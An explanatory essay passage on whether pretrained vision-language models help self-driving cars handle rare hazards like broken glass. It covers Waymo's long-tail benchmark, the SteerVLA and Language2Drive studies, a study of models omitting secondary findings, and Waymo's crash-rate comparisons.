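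Mitchell also doubts that understanding is a single thing that a system either has or lacks. A chatbot can write a coherent short story and then give strange answers to questions about it. On this view, a model might understand broken glass well enough to describe the danger but not well enough to steer around it. The third premise would then be partly true, but a car would need knowledge that affects its driving.

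### How words could help a car avoid glass

A vision-language model learns from text as well as pictures, and people have written a great deal about flat tyres, the weight of plastic bags and what lies under floodwater. This text gives the model evidence about harm that an ordinary driving dataset leaves out. For example, pictures of glass do not record the punctures it causes, and neither do the paths of drivers who failed to see it. This extra evidence is the best reason to think that pretraining could bring a learned rule closer to the intended concept.

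A vision-language-action model tries to use that knowledge for driving. Hu and colleagues write its calculation as

a = H(F(x))

where x is the input, F is the pretrained vision-language model, H is an action head, and a is the resulting action, often a series of points for the car to pass through.

Suppose there is broken glass ahead and the navigation command is "go straight". An image encoder converts the camera pictures into lists of numbers, and a connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the pictures together with the command and the car's speed. The action head then produces the path. It may write out coordinates as text, calculate them directly, choose among ready-made paths, or refine random noise into a path.

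Several things can stop what the model has read about glass from affecting the path it plans. For example, the camera picture may not show the glass clearly enough. Waymo's baseline model for its long-tail dataset combines all eight camera pictures into one 768-by-768-pixel image, which leaves each camera about 270 by 270 pixels. If a camera covers 50 degrees, one pixel spans about 20 centimetres of road at 60 metres, so scattered glass would be invisible at that distance.

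Even if the glass is visible, the model still has to connect the glints with the word "glass" and with what it learned about tyres from text. The action head then has to use that connection. If the action head was trained on drivers who usually drove over glass, steering around it would have increased the training loss. Further training on driving can also erase abilities the model gained in pretraining.

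One remedy is to use a large, slow model to interpret the scene and a small, fast one to drive. Hu and colleagues call this a dual-system design. It can protect the larger model's knowledge, but the larger model must then pass the smaller one everything it needs, quickly enough for it to act.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Waymo's dataset of unusual scenes tests whether models that can use general knowledge choose better paths. It contains 4,021 driving segments recorded by eight cameras, with 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Some show animals, glass, metal debris or flooded roads.

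The figure of 0.03 per cent is the share of driving that such scenes make up. In a sample of 6,391,012 miles, Waymo's software selected 6,888 miles as unusual, or about 0.1 per cent, and people then kept about 30 per cent of these. That is roughly one mile in 3,000, so a fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover more than 600 such miles in that time. The dataset therefore tests uncommon driving, but much of it is not new to Waymo. The software selected scenes using rules and searches that people had written, so it would tend to miss anything they had not thought of.

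For each scene, trained raters choose three possible paths and score them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults. A model gets a rated path's full score if the model's own path stays close enough to the rated one. Beyond that distance the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

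At speeds of about 40 km/h or more, "close enough" means within 1 metre to either side after three seconds and within 1.8 metres after five. If the best path passes 30 centimetres to the left of a brick, a path 90 centimetres further right gets the same score, although it may put a wheel on the brick. The score can distinguish stopping from continuing, or turning left from turning right, but it is too coarse to show whether a car would miss a small object.

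Xu and colleagues compare six methods whose developers published detailed reports after the 2025 challenge.

| Method | Uses a language model? | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |

Poutine's lead is an encouraging sign that general knowledge helps, but AutoVLA barely beat Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network that uses only the three front cameras. All three language-model methods use Qwen2.5 and write out their reasoning before choosing a path, so a pretrained model does not guarantee a good result. Poutine's reinforcement learning used the rater score itself as the reward, while AutoVLA's rewarded closeness to the recorded path, which may explain much of the gap between them.

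These results date from 2025. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal challenge in 2026 but is keeping its leaderboards open, so later entries may have overtaken Poutine.

### One model that instructs another

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the dual-system design in simulation. The first model takes the front camera picture, describes nearby road users and writes an instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly right. The second model receives the picture and the instruction, but not the description. If the first model detects broken glass but writes only "continue", the second has to detect the glass on its own.

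To train both models, the researchers needed driving recordings with detailed instructions, so they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the pictures and the car's subsequent movement and had it describe what the car did. The training text therefore describes a path that a driver program had already chosen. It can teach a model to connect words with movements, but it does not correct the program's bad choices.

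They tested the system on the 220 scenarios of Bench2Drive, using a driving score that combines progress with penalties for infractions. SimLingo, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, scored 85.94. Splitting the work between two models raised the score to 88.81, and the more detailed text raised it to 90.71. On 11 kinds of long-tail scenario, including roadworks, accidents and blocked junctions, the full system beat SimLingo by an average of 8.04 points.

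The larger gain on difficult scenarios is what one would expect if general knowledge helped. However, both models started from InternVL2-1B, a small model from 2024. People had also scripted the scenarios in advance, and none included an object that the simulator's designers had not foreseen. On nuScenes recordings of real driving, the system only matched existing methods.

Gao and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without training it for driving, a scene in which a construction site blocked the lane. It could roughly describe the scene but struggled to say what the car should do next. Their trained model produced a suitable instruction.

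Speed is still a problem. The two models took 2.51 seconds to respond on one graphics processor. The simulator could pause during that time, but a real car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 35 metres. Gao and colleagues had not tried to make the system faster, but they expect standard methods to help.

### Whether the instruction changes the path

Language can bring general knowledge into driving only if it influences the car's path. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running the same scene twice with different instructions. For example, a passenger might ask the car to turn left in one run and go straight in the other. Both actions are safe and possible, and a program with full information about the scene completed both. A car that always turns left would pass the first run but fail the pair, which requires following both instructions.

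The main experiment used 64 such pairs in a simulator, with three wordings of each instruction, so each model made 384 runs. The six main models were LMDrive from 2024, SimLingo from 2025, and the more recent Alpamayo 1.5 from NVIDIA, OneVL, Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B and Impromptu-VLA. LMDrive did best on single instructions but completed only 12.24 per cent of them. In 93.2 per cent of all successful runs, the model failed when the instruction changed.

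That figure mostly reflects how rarely the models succeeded at all, and does not prove that they ignored their instructions. If a model completes 8 per cent of instructions, and success on one instruction in a pair is independent of success on the other, then 92 per cent of the time that it completes one, it will fail the other. The table compares the number of pairs that models completed with the number expected if successes are independent and both instructions are equally difficult.

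| Model and test | Single instructions completed | Pairs completed | Pairs expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, simulator | 8.07% | 1.04% | 0.65% |
| SimLingo, simulator | 7.81% | 1.04% | 0.61% |
| LMDrive, simulator | 12.24% | 0% | 1.50% |
| DriveMA-2B, recorded Waymo scenes | 38.38% | 1.24% | 14.73% |

In the simulator, Alpamayo and SimLingo completed slightly more pairs than expected. LMDrive completed fewer, but this difference could be chance, because there were only 192 pairs of runs, many in the same scenes. DriveMA-2B's result, in the last row, is much stronger evidence. It chose a suitable path for more than a third of the instructions but almost never for both instructions in a pair, which suggests that it usually chose the same kind of path regardless of the instruction.

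A direct comparison of paths for 441 pairs of instructions in recorded Waymo scenes supports this. The two reference paths in each pair were 3.96 metres apart on average. When the instruction changed, the paths produced by four models shifted by averages of only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, which is too little to be a switch between turning and going straight.

A model can also drive well without following instructions. In 30 pairs set in reconstructions of real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road, and it scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress. But it completed none of the pairs and followed 11.67 per cent of the individual instructions.

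These results weaken the case for relying on a model's written explanation. If a passenger's request to turn left barely changes the path, the model's own note that "the bag looks heavy" may not change it either. The models may still use general knowledge. For example, a model could recognise a rock from its pretraining and avoid it without any instruction. The tests covered only models with publicly released weights, so they do not establish how Waymo's or Tesla's current systems respond to language.

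### Hazards that a model can report but doesn't

A model can also fail to mention a danger because its task is too narrow. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each containing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. Models read each description under different instructions, such as to work up the nodule in detail or to report all clinically significant findings.

When asked to report everything, the models reported the second finding almost every time. When asked about the nodule, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the second finding in 53 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent and GPT-4o in 8 per cent. So the models had the relevant knowledge but often did not use it.

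Shin then gave three more capable models a subset of 24 descriptions. When asked only about the nodule, GPT-5 never reported the second finding, although only 9 of its answers were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported it, even when told not to. Some of the models were already old when Shin ran these tests in June 2026 (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025), and all now have stronger successors. The difference between Opus and the others suggests that models don't inevitably omit the finding, and that whether they do depends partly on how a company trains them.

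A smaller set of 36 written driving scenarios paired a vehicle ahead with another hazard. Models again left out the hazard when asked only about the vehicle, though less often than in the medical cases. Shin attributes the difference to the driving hazards being more noticeable. The scenarios involved no images or actual driving, so they are only indirect evidence about self-driving cars. Asking for the status of the vehicle ahead also poorly represents a self-driving car's task, which includes avoiding everything in its path.

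As a remedy, a second model checked each narrow report against the original description for dangerous omissions. It recovered all of them in 24 medical cases, but raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases where nothing was missing. A doctor might accept that rate for a check that runs once per scan, but a car that checked its surroundings once a second would get a false alert about every eight seconds. The method would have to make far fewer errors before it could control the brakes.

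Shin wrote the study alone, and language models judged most of the answers, with spot checks by hand. Two of the 12 pictures in a related image experiment later turned out not to be chest X-rays, though excluding them did not change the direction of the results. The main finding needs independent replication.

### Whether the answer depends on the picture

A convincing description of a hazard is evidence of perception only if the model needed the picture to produce it. In the Quanta interview, Mitchell describes an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, the system could still answer the questions because it could infer the answers from the wording.

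She compares this with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner, or when the questioner did not know the answer. It had been getting its correct answers by reading people's faces.

The planner VAD had a similar fault, since its paths barely changed when researchers blanked its camera images. Waymo's long-tail scenes should make it harder to plan well without using the images, because the right path often depends on something unusual in view. Yet when Xu and colleagues added more cameras to a version of their baseline, its score rose only from 7.22 to 7.30. This small gain does not show that the model ignored its original camera, since most of the important hazards may be in front.

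A better test for the paper bag would change only the object. Engineers could show a model the same road with an empty bag, a visibly full bag and a rock of the same size, and compare the paths it takes. If the model writes "this rock could damage the car" but takes the same path as for the empty bag, its knowledge about the rock isn't affecting its driving. If it writes the same sentence when the picture is blank, the sentence isn't based on the picture.

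### Whether safe driving needs understanding

A car might not need human concepts. It could leave more room than people do, never get drunk or tired, look in every direction at once, and stop when unsure. How far systems must understand a situation to act reliably outside their training was an open question even at Mitchell's 2018 workshop. Crash rates are the best evidence for the view that they can act reliably without understanding.

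Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars and human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The cars drove 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Their rate of crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death was 85 per cent lower than the human benchmark, and their rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92 per cent lower.

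In a separate study, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared driverless cars with human drivers using liability claims. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues counted 9 property damage claims and 2 bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They estimated that human drivers would have generated 78 and 26 over the same distance. Claims are a useful check because people have a financial reason to make them, but Waymo employees co-wrote this paper too.

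Waymo has a commercial interest in both results, and any comparison depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic. Still, the differences are so large that only a very big error in the human baseline would reverse them. The comparisons also avoid one of Mitchell's main complaints about AI testing, because crash rates come from actual driving. She points out that passing benchmark tasks is not the same as doing a job, and cites the 2016 prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists, who are now in short supply.

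These averages include any rare events the cars encountered, so over the miles studied, failures on edge cases did not outweigh the cars' advantages in ordinary traffic. That is a serious objection to inferring from brittleness alone that driverless cars must be more dangerous than people.

The averages cannot show that the cars handle every kind of rare event well, because many kinds may never have occurred in those miles. Deaths are also rare. At the human rate of roughly one per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about two deaths in 200 million miles and have about a 14 per cent chance of none.

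An average, like a test score, can become outdated. Waymo's cars drove the 56.7 million miles before the company opened its freeway service in November 2025, so those miles provide no evidence about how its passenger service handles closed freeway lanes. Because every car runs much the same software, a new fault can affect the whole fleet at once.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed freeway lane.

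The rates measure the whole service, including its maps, limits on where cars may drive, independent checks and remote staff. They therefore support the claim that a company can build a service that is safer than human drivers without first giving its cars human concepts. But they don't show whether a particular network avoids glass because it represents the danger to tyres, because it avoids anything that glints, or because it has rarely encountered glass.
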